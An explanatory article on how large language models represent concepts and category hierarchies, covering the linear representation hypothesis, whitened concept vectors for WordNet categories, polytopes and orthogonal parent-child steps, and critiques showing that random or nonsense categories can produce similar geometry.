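# How concepts are represented inside large language models: geometric, symbolic and implicit ontologies

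## What is a concept, and where in a language model could one be found?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Nobody gives it a list of the kinds of things in the world, but its answers follow such a list fairly well. For example, a model will generally treat a canary as a bird and a bird as an animal. Researchers in machine learning, linguistics and philosophy have been trying to find out what inside the network corresponds to categories like these, and whether anything there corresponds to the way the categories are nested.

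### What a concept does

In the broadest sense, a concept is whatever lets a system treat different things as being of one kind. A sparrow and a penguin look and behave quite differently, but someone with the concept "bird" can group them together. This grouping is useful because it supports inference. In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), someone who recognises a thing as a bird can expect that it may well fly off. Someone who learns that birds have feathers can also store that fact and apply it to every bird they meet later. Concepts also combine, so anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can think that Bryce loves Anji. Many theorists reserve the word "concept" for things that recombine this freely, a requirement philosophers call the generality constraint.

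Beyond this, there is little agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes rival views on which a concept is a mental representation, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats), or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Machine learning researchers tend to use simpler definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any factor that one can change in isolation, such as whether a text is in English or French. This definition works for pairs of opposites but is harder to apply to "bird", which has no natural opposite.

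Logicians distinguish a concept's extension from its intension. The extension of "bird" is the set of all birds, and its intension is the set of properties that people associate with birds, such as having two legs and hatching from eggs. The extension of "pet fish" is simply the things that are both pets and fish, but the intensions of "pet" and "fish" don't combine so simply. Hampton (2012) points out in *Thinking Intuitively* that pet fish live in aquaria, which is true neither of pets in general nor of fish in general, and that they are not warm and cuddly, as pets are supposed to be. In one of Hampton's experiments, people did not count chess as a sport but did count it as "a sport which is a game". Imperfectly nested categories would therefore not be enough to distinguish a model from people.

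### Ontologies and WordNet

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. In computing, an ontology is a catalogue of categories and the relations among them, sometimes including individual things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* quotes a popular description of an ontology as "a specification of a conceptualization". An ontology is explicit if someone has written it in symbols, and implicit if it shows only in a system's behaviour or internal numbers.

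Most experiments on language models take their reference hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building by hand in 1985. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning, so that {board, plank} and {board, committee} keep two meanings of "board" apart. Labelled pointers connect the synsets. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, give entries of this form:

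    { tree, plant,@ conifer,~ alder,~ ... }
    { plant, flora, organism,@ tree,~ ... }

In WordNet, @ marks a pointer up to a more general term and ~ marks a pointer down to a more specific one. "Tree" points up to "plant" and down to "conifer", because a tree is a kind of plant and a conifer is a kind of tree. This "is a kind of" relation is called hypernymy, and the test for it is whether native speakers accept a sentence such as "a maple is a kind of tree". The relation is transitive. WordNet's chain for "canary" runs through finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate to animal, so a canary is an animal although no single pointer connects the two. Each term inherits the properties of everything above it and adds at least one that distinguishes it from its neighbours.

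People built WordNet, and some of their decisions could have gone otherwise. For example, the lexicographers made "cat" the general term for both house cats and big cats, although most people take it to mean a house cat. It is also unclear whether people store categories in a hierarchy like WordNet's. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are kinds of bird. Many psychologists concluded from results like this that human memory for nouns is not an inheritance system. Miller and colleagues kept the inheritance system, supposing that reaction times reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean. A researcher who finds WordNet's tree inside a model has therefore found a match with a careful piece of lexicography, but not necessarily with human minds.

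### From a sentence to the next token

Given the unfinished sentence "A canary is a kind of", a language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, weighted by relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the vector at the final position sums up the text so far for predicting what follows. This vector is called the context vector, written λ(x) for a text x.

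The model also has one fixed vector for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). The two together give the probability that y comes next:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The exponential turns every score into a positive number. Dividing each of these numbers by their total over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one.

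Real models use vectors with thousands of entries, but the whole calculation fits in a table if we use vectors with two entries, a vocabulary of three tokens and an invented context vector of (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Inner product with (2, 1) | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 87.6% |
| fish | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.72 | 11.8% |
| piano | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.6% |

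Training adjusts the model's numbers, over a very large number of examples, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this procedure specifies categories such as bird or animal. If the model contains these categories, it is because they helped with prediction.

### Directions, probes and steering

In the toy example, the first entry separates the animals from the piano and the second separates the bird from the fish. Subtracting the vector for "fish" from the vector for "bird" gives (0, 2), a direction that one could label fish-to-bird. Its inner product with the context vector is 2. The odds between the two words are e raised to this number, so "bird" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "fish".

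The inner product of two vectors depends on their lengths and on how closely their directions align. Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal, and their inner product is zero. Orthogonality matters because changing a vector in one direction doesn't affect its inner product with any vector orthogonal to that direction. For example, adding (0, −2) to the context vector makes it (2, −1), which swaps the probabilities of "bird" and "fish" but leaves "piano" at 0.6%.

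Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal state to change its output. To read a property from the model's internal vectors, such as whether a text is about a bird, researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold. They then measure its accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real models, like the toy model, encode concepts as directions. Park and colleagues found that people had used it to mean several things: that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes only that concept. They proved connections among these meanings under stated assumptions, and found such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which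 is small by 2026 standards.

Probe results need careful interpretation. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in the training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. A probe can also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for "my" pieces and "your" pieces, from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99 per cent, which showed that the information had been there in linear form.

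Training does not determine the angles between vectors either. If we double the first entry of every unembedding vector and halve the first entry of the context vector, every inner product between context and token stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the vectors for "bird" and "fish" change from (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. Anyone who claims that two concepts are orthogonal in a model must therefore first justify a way of measuring angles.

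Park and colleagues choose one on the principle that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as language and gender, should come out orthogonal. They assume that learning that a randomly drawn vocabulary word is French reveals next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of suitable inner products, and of these they use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

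where Cov(γ) records how the unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary. The effect is the same as whitening, that is, rescaling the space until the vocabulary's vectors vary equally and without correlation in every direction, and then measuring angles in the ordinary way. After the rescaling, one vector can serve both to measure a concept and to steer it.

Researchers also have to choose where in the model to look. The probability rule involves only the context vector after the last layer and the unembedding vectors, so theorems built on it hold only there, as Lee and colleagues insist. Yet in the studies they collect, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and become less effective towards the end. Unembedding vectors are also limited because there is only one per token, so a method that relies on them cannot handle "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", where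 the names span several tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) takes this limit as its starting point.

### Three approaches

The geometric approach studies the shape of concepts in a model's vector spaces. A pair of opposites may correspond to a direction, but a category like "animal" needs a different shape. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., extends the earlier work to categories by representing them as polytopes, the solids spanned by a set of corner points. Park et al. estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the open-weight models Gemma and LLaMA-3. Such work usually starts from a list of concepts that people have drawn up, though some methods look for directions without one.

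The symbolic approach tries to write out a model's categories and their relations as an explicit ontology, like WordNet but derived from the model. One way is to question the model and assemble its answers. Another is to use the model's vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same two vector spaces and also treats attributes as directions. If these directions can show which objects have which attributes, the results can be put in a table, and a mathematical method called formal concept analysis can build a hierarchy of concepts from it. Each concept is a set of objects (its extension) paired with the attributes they share (its intension).

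The implicit approach concerns why training on prediction alone should produce any of this structure. An old idea in linguistics is that you can tell a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies this idea to hierarchies. It predicts that in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector learned from its neighbours in text, the directions along which the vectors vary most will separate broad categories first and then finer ones. The same pattern extends to large language models. The paper accepts that the hierarchical geometry is real but disputes that it has to come from exactly orthogonal concept directions, so the approaches can agree on what structure a model has while disagreeing about its cause.

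### Present, used, grasped

A successful probe shows that a model contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses that information. Even if the model does use it, the model may not grasp the concept. Researchers and journalists often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next.

Millière and Buckner use grammar to illustrate the gap between information being present in a model and being used by it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", not "is". If a probe can detect from the internal vectors that the subject is plural, the information is present, but it might be a by-product that no later computation uses. To test for use, researchers can erase the information about number and leave the rest intact. If the verbs then stop agreeing, the model was relying on that information. Similarly, a direction that separates texts about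 birds from other texts, however cleanly, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

Grasping a concept requires more, starting with the possibility of getting it wrong. Philosophers discuss a frog whose brain enters a certain state when it sees flies and occasionally when it sees bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Responding to a bee is an error only if the state is supposed to represent something in particular, such as flies, and on the accounts that Millière and Buckner favour, a history of evolution or learning determines what that is. Even a state that can be mistaken in this way may not amount to grasping a concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether having the concept of a star requires understanding it completely, and whether there is only one way to have it. Measurements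 on vectors cannot settle whether a model grasps a concept until someone has specified what grasping requires.

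## How can a category and its place in a hierarchy be geometric objects?

The idea that concepts are directions is older than large language models. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues argued that, in word vectors learned from text, the step from "man" to "woman" points the same way as the step from "king" to "queen". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" therefore gives a vector near "queen", and the shared direction seems to represent the contrast between male and female.

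Parallel steps are only a pattern among vectors, though, and a pattern could exist without affecting what a model writes. Park and colleagues therefore stated the linear representation hypothesis in terms of predictions. Take a concept W with two values, such as male (0) and female (1). A direction v represents W if, for every context vector λ and every positive step size α,

P(W = 1 | λ + αv) > P(W = 1 | λ)

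P(Z | λ + αv) = P(Z | λ)

where Z is any concept that can vary freely of W. In words, moving along the direction makes a female word more likely to come next, and leaves unrelated concepts exactly as probable as before. Language and gender can vary freely of each other because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot, since a word can't become French and Russian at once.

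### Right angles for unrelated concepts

Training does not fix the angles between vectors, so a model has many equivalent stretched copies. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes freely varying concepts orthogonal. Finding one by trial would require reliable directions for thousands of concepts, so they use the vocabulary instead. If s is the direction that steers language and t the direction that steers gender, a randomly drawn token with vector γ has one inner product with s and another with t. These two scores are uncorrelated if a word's language doesn't predict its gender, so their covariance, sᵀ Cov(γ) t, must be zero. This determines the inner product except for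 one free scale per dimension. Setting every scale to one gives uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v as the inner product of u and v, although Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for this last choice.

In practice they rescale both spaces:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x)

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector, g(y) is the whitened vector of token y, and ℓ(x) is the matching context vector. Whitening undoes the kind of stretch that reduced the angle between "bird" and "fish" from 90 to 53 degrees in the toy model. If doubling the first entry makes the vocabulary vary twice as widely along the first axis as along the second, whitening halves that entry and returns (2, 1) and (2, −1) to (1, 1) and (1, −1). After whitening, the difference between the token vectors for "king" and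 "queen" can also steer a context from male to female.

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 contrasts, most of them from a standard set of word analogies. For each contrast, they left out one word pair, averaged the steps between the words in the other pairs, and checked whether the omitted pair's step pointed the same way. In 26 of the 27 contrasts, it matched the average direction far more closely than the steps between randomly paired words did. The exception was the contrast between a thing and its part. The directions for most contrasts were also nearly orthogonal to each other, and several of the overlaps had a plausible explanation. For example, capitalisation overlapped with English-to-French and with the pairs involving German, but not with French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters.

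They also steered the model by adding the male-to-female direction. Without it, the most likely word after "Long live the" was "king". As they added more of it, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. At the largest step, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". Few English sentences begin "Long live the women", so a large step seems to favour female words even where they fit the sentence badly.

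Later work by some of the same researchers gives a reason for caution about steering. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) gave the newer Gemma-3-4B a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and tried to change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains" by adding a linear probe's vector. During the shift, the unrelated word "to" gained considerable probability. They argue that the distance between context vectors should reflect how much the resulting predictions differ, and that no flat geometry captures this everywhere. Their proposed method instead shifts the average of the token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and then finds the context vector that produces the shifted average. They prove that this disturbs other concepts as little as possible. Whitening measures distance the same way throughout the space, so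 it is best regarded as an approximation.

### Why "animal" needs a length

A category such as "animal" has no natural opposite, so Park et al. define it as the set of all tokens that name an animal. One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set of bird tokens lies inside the set of animal tokens.

They then add a condition to the definition of a direction. Moving along the "animal" direction must make animals more likely without changing the odds between one kind of animal and another. If it favoured mammals over birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

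Adding a vector v to the context changes the log odds between two tokens y₁ and y₀ by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the context was. If both tokens are animals, such as "cat" and "dog", the condition requires the odds to stay the same, so both must have the same inner product with v. The same goes for any two tokens that are not animals. In the ideal case, then, all animal tokens share one value, and all other tokens share a lower one, which a shift of the origin can set to zero.

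The shared value also supplies something that a bare direction lacks. A direction has no length, and without lengths there is no definite answer to what "bird" minus "animal" would be. Suppose the vector of length one in the animal direction has inner product b with every animal token. Park et al. make the concept vector b units long. Its inner product with each animal token is then b times b, which is its own squared length:

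v(animal) · g(y) = ‖v(animal)‖² if y is an animal token, and 0 otherwise

If we drop a perpendicular from any animal token onto the line through v(animal), it lands at the tip of v(animal). Perpendiculars from all other tokens land at the origin. The invented three-entry vectors in this table meet this condition for three concepts at once.

| Token | Whitened vector | With v(animal) = (2, 0, 0) | With v(bird) = (2, 2, 0) | With v(mammal) = (2, −2, 0) |
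|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| penguin | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| dog | (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| piano | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared lengths of the three concept vectors are 4, 8 and 8, as the condition requires. The third entry is not used in any of the three concepts, so it can distinguish a sparrow from a penguin.

Park et al. expect a trained network to meet the condition only approximately, with the values for animal words clustered around a single number, the values for other words clustered around zero, and a gap between the clusters that is wide compared with their spread. Still, the ideal condition doesn't allow for degrees of membership, although people take longer to confirm that an ostrich is a bird than that a robin is. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* uses a weaker condition, treating an attribute as a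 half-space, the region on one side of a threshold.

### Polytopes

Once concepts have vectors with lengths, a set of alternatives has a shape. Park et al. represent the category {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as the polytope with the four concept vectors as its corners. It consists of every weighted average of the four vectors with non-negative weights that add up to one. The edge from v(mammal) to v(bird) is the direction that makes birds more likely and mammals less likely.

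If a model can set the probabilities of the alternatives independently, the polytope must be a simplex. If the vectors for three alternatives, mammals, birds and fish, lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammals and birds. If the vectors form a triangle, moving towards the fish corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. For four alternatives, the same argument gives a tetrahedron.

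Any list of concepts with vectors spans some polytope, even {dog, sandwich, running}, an example from Park et al. So the existence of a polytope is not evidence that a category is natural.

### Why a child differs from its parent at a right angle

The central result of Park et al. is about the step from a general concept to a more specific one. If both concepts have vectors of the kind just described, then

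v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

In the toy example, v(bird) − v(animal) is (0, 2, 0), which is orthogonal to (2, 0, 0). The general argument has four steps.

1. All animal tokens have the same inner product with v(animal). Adding v(animal) to a context therefore leaves the odds between "sparrow" and "dog" as they were.
2. Let d be the difference v(bird) − v(animal). Its inner product with every bird token is ‖v(bird)‖² − ‖v(animal)‖². With every other animal token it is −‖v(animal)‖², and with tokens outside the animals it is zero. So d separates birds from other animals, and it draws no distinction within either group. It is the direction of the contrast between "some other animal" and "bird".
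3. In the whitened space, the direction that steers a contrast also measures it. How far a context favours birds over other animals therefore depends on its inner product with d.
4. Adding v(animal) to the context changes that inner product by v(animal) · d. By the first step, the preference for birds over other animals must not change. So v(animal) · d is zero.

Similar reasoning shows that the contrast between mammals and birds is orthogonal both to v(animal) and to the contrast between plants and animals. Successive steps down the tree, such as organism to animal and animal to bird, are also orthogonal. The vector for "bird" is then the sum of three orthogonal vectors: the vector for "organism", the step from organism to animal, and the step from animal to bird. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths, so more specific concepts have longer vectors.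 This is a close geometric counterpart of WordNet's scheme, in which a term inherits everything above it and adds something that distinguishes it.

The theorem shows what the geometry must be if concept vectors exist, but only measurement can show whether a trained model has them.

### Estimating 957 concept vectors

Park et al. took their concepts from WordNet. For each synset they collected all the words below it in the hierarchy, so that "dog" is included under both "mammal" and "animal", and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters.

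The simplest estimate of a concept vector is the average of its members' whitened vectors. When Park et al. tried this, the projections of the member words scattered widely. They preferred a form of linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for separating groups. It multiplies the average by the inverse of the members' covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which the members differ more. They then set the vector's length to the members' average projection onto it.

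Park et al. estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the remaining 30 per cent. A good fit to the words used in the estimate would prove little, because Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 entries and some vector will give 50 arbitrary words almost any chosen values. For the test, they divided each word's inner product with the concept vector by the vector's squared length, which in theory gives 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun concepts, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0, and the results for verb concepts were similar. The vectors therefore capture something that the members of a WordNet category share.

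The predicted right angles also appeared. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero. (The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it is zero at a right angle.) The results for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, were much the same. When Park et al. centred the vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines moved away from zero, so the finding depends on the choice of inner product. They also compared the result with randomly chosen parents and shuffled vectors, though *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* repeats the measurement on Gemma 2B, finds angles close to, but not exactly, 90 degrees,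 and attributes them to which words occur together.

Park et al. also tested whether changing a parent contrast affects a child contrast. When they added the plant-to-animal direction to context vectors, the log odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 170. The log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average. That change varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal commonly shifted by a factor of up to about three in either direction. The test is also less independent than it may appear, because the change in log odds follows directly from the token vectors, whatever the context, and Park et al. estimated the concept vectors for this test without holding out any words.

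WordNet was difficult to use because its subdivisions of "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", which few people would think of first. For their pictures of the animal polytope, Park et al. had ChatGPT-4 list words for mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked the lists by hand. The triangle spanned by fish, mammal and bird was orthogonal to the vector for "animal", as predicted.

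### Single tokens and hidden layers

The method relies on unembedding vectors, so it covers only concepts that a model can express in single tokens, and it excludes a category if too few of its members are single tokens. The word "seal" also has the same vector whether it means the animal or the stamp. Park et al. regard the geometry of the hidden layers as an open question.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for the same right angles in the hidden layers of 19 language models and 25 image models. They took the hierarchy from WordNet and represented each concept by the average of its members' whitened vectors. The cosine between parent and child vectors averaged about 0.72, while the step from parent to child was nearly orthogonal to the parent at every layer. The steps from a parent to two of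 its children pointed somewhat apart, with a cosine of about −0.30. Park et al. show that averages over nested sets of random vectors also produce right angles, so the right angles found here are weaker evidence than they seem if a parent's members include its children's.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues asked whether a single linear map can turn a model's hidden-layer representation of a thing into that of its parent, for example "Osaka" into "Japan". They built hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. These include relations other than hypernymy in WordNet's sense, such as part to whole (Osaka and Japan) and individual to category (Lionel Messi and footballer). For each model, they kept only the items it could place correctly in a multiple-choice question, so the scores reflect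 how linearly the model encodes what it knows rather than how much it knows.

For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, Sakata and colleagues fitted a map of the form

R(s) = Ws + b

where s is the hidden vector at the last token of the child's name, and R(s) approximates the vector for the parent at a later layer. They didn't train W by trial and error. They measured how the later vector responds to small changes in s, and averaged the results over eight examples. Running the map backwards from a parent such as "Japan" gives a vector among the children's vectors, a kind of prototype for things that are part of Japan.

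They scored these prototypes on accuracy and on what they call causality. Accuracy is how often a thing has its largest inner product with its true parent's prototype. Causality is how often steering works. For example, they take "Paris is part of", subtract the prototype for France, add the one for Germany, and check whether "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". They trained and tested on different branches of the hierarchy. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the accuracy of a simpler method that averages the vectors of a parent's children.

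| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy of simple averaging | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each level has its own map, so the answers don't have to form a consistent chain. The prototypes placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but then correctly in Eastern Asia and in Asia. They placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans, but then wrongly among the fish. Recovering each link of a hierarchy separately therefore doesn't show that the model has the hierarchy as a whole.

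Sakata and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and larger models did not do better. On the items that all four models could answer, steering for organisms succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, but only 12 per cent in the largest, Qwen3 14B, although accuracy in Qwen3 14B was still 0.80. They suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear. In all the models, the maps worked best when restricted to roughly 150 to 250 of the model's 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions.

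To test whether a model has one general "parent of" operation, researchers trained a map on one domain and applied it to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but steering success fell sharply, and for some pairs steering almost never worked. The model therefore seems to use separate sets of directions for the parents of places and the parents of people, even though a map trained on one domain often stays accurate in the other.

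Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains share a common shape. They compared the clouds of prototypes using a method that links points at increasing distances and tracks how clusters merge and loops form. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text such as film reviews. However, the prototypes had gone through the inverse map, averaging and rescaling to length one, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model, so the processing may explain some of the gap.

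## Would made-up categories show the same geometry?

The right angles Park et al. measured are evidence about Gemma-2B only if meaningless categories don't also produce them. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They reran the original code with the same settings on material that should not have shown the pattern, and got much the same pictures each time.

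They first tested emotions, using word lists from ChatGPT. Because joy and sadness are opposites, they expected words for joy to have negative inner products with the sadness vector. Instead, the inner products scattered around zero, as if joy and sadness were unrelated. They then made up five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things. The plots again showed right angles, and the categories formed a simplex, as the animal categories had. Finally, they repeated the animal test with Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors replaced by random numbers. The right angles and polytopes still appeared, even though random numbers contain no information about animals.

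The random-number test has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which researchers using probes and other methods found plausible structure in networks with random weights. It recommends running the same method on a randomised network and comparing the results.

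### Why random vectors are nearly orthogonal

Golechha and colleagues give two reasons for their results, one of which is the number of dimensions. When we multiply two random vectors entry by entry and add up the products, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions this is about 0.022, so two random vectors are typically within one or two degrees of a right angle.

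The other reason is whitening. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, far too many for that, but Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening still brings most of them close to it. A short calculation supports them. Whitening implies that, for two tokens x and y drawn independently at random,

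average of (g(x) · g(y))² = n

average of ‖g(x)‖² = n

A typical inner product is therefore about √n, and a typical squared length is n. Their ratio is 1/√n, the same as for random vectors, whatever the model has learned. No other linear rescaling could make this ratio smaller. But the average covers about 33 billion pairs of tokens, so "dog" and "wolf" can still be far from orthogonal as long as most pairs are nearly orthogonal.

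Polytopes are even easier to get. Three random points almost never lie on a line, and four almost never lie in a plane, so almost any small set of categories will form a simplex. Kiho Park, the original paper's first author, replied on LessWrong that the paper's contribution here was to give concept vectors definite lengths. The theory makes one prediction that could fail, which is that each category's tokens gather at its own corner of the simplex. Park describes the tokens as slightly dispersed.

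### A hierarchy of six tokens

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length one. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and the rest "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". None of this means anything, but they say that the predicted relations between parents and children will hold anyway. They set v(blegg) = a + b + c and v(lant) = a. With these vectors, the parent-child relation actually fails:

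v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1 − 3 = −2

The mistake is in the length, since a concept vector's inner product with each member must equal its own squared length. The vector a + b + c has an inner product of 1 with each blegg, but its squared length is 3. If we divide it by 3, both numbers become 1/3, and the relation holds:

v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

So the objection survives the correction. A hierarchy that somebody invented on the spot can satisfy the theorem exactly.

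The example also idealises by treating the token vectors as orthogonal. Park et al. subtract the average token vector before whitening, which makes the token vectors sum to zero, and vectors that sum to zero cannot all be orthogonal. The inner product of a with itself is 1, so its inner products with the other five must add up to −1, or −0.2 each on average. If every pair of different tokens has an inner product of exactly −0.2, the inner product of v(blegg) with v(lant) and the squared length of v(blegg) are both 0.2, so the parent-child relation still holds. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the effect on any one pair is negligible.

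Nested categories also produce right angles for a more general reason. The corrected blegg vector is the average of its members' vectors. Suppose that all concept vectors are averages, and that each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child. The parent's vector is then the average of its children's vectors, weighted by their numbers of words. With the same weights, the steps from parent to child average out to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent. An individual child can still deviate from a right angle if its words have unusually high or low inner products with the parent's vector, but in random data this happens only by chance. Park et al. describe their estimates as similar to plain averages.

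### Words that define their own axes

A reader's comment under Golechha and colleagues' post explains why the plots of real and nonsense categories look alike. Park et al. plotted mammal words against an animal axis and a mammal axis. Both axes were computed partly from those same words, so the words were bound to score highly on both. The same is true of nonsense words plotted against nonsense axes. The reader added that the code seems to remove from the mammal axis whatever it shares with the animal axis, which puts the two at right angles by construction.

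To estimate the strength of this effect, suppose 100 words have random whitened vectors and the category's vector is their average. Each word's inner product with the average includes a hundredth of the word's own squared length, which is 2,048/100, or about 20. The other 99 words add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Members therefore score around 20 and all other words around 0, with the same spread in both groups, so the nonsense category is clearly separated from the rest of the vocabulary. But a new word added to the category without recalculating the average will score around 0, like any outsider. Distinguishing a real category from a random one therefore requires a test on held-out members, because a plot of the original members would show separation in both cases.

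Another problem with the plot of emotions, Park pointed out, was that it showed joy words in a plane spanned by vectors for sadness and for emotion in general, when nobody had estimated a vector for joy. Park estimated one from the same word lists and found that the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times what is typical of random vectors. The cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees, although the post had presented the two as orthogonal.

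Golechha and colleagues also worry that if opposites aren't negatively related, steering in both directions becomes impossible. In the theory, though, adding or subtracting the difference between the two concept vectors steers the model in either direction, whatever the angle between them.

### Shuffling the vocabulary

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised version adds several. The most informative one gives each word the vector of another, randomly chosen word. This keeps the trained vectors and WordNet's nested lists of words, and removes only the match between them. As Park notes, this amounts to using random concepts with the same nesting, so it comes closest to answering directly whether nonsense categories would pass the held-out test. The table gives Park et al.'s results for nouns in Gemma-2B.

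| Measurement | Original vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out members' scores (members should score 1, other words 0) | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Cosine between parent and step to child, using all words | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate 70% sample of words for each concept | close to 0 | around −0.2 |
| Cosine between siblings, such as bird and mammal | clearly positive | close to 0 |

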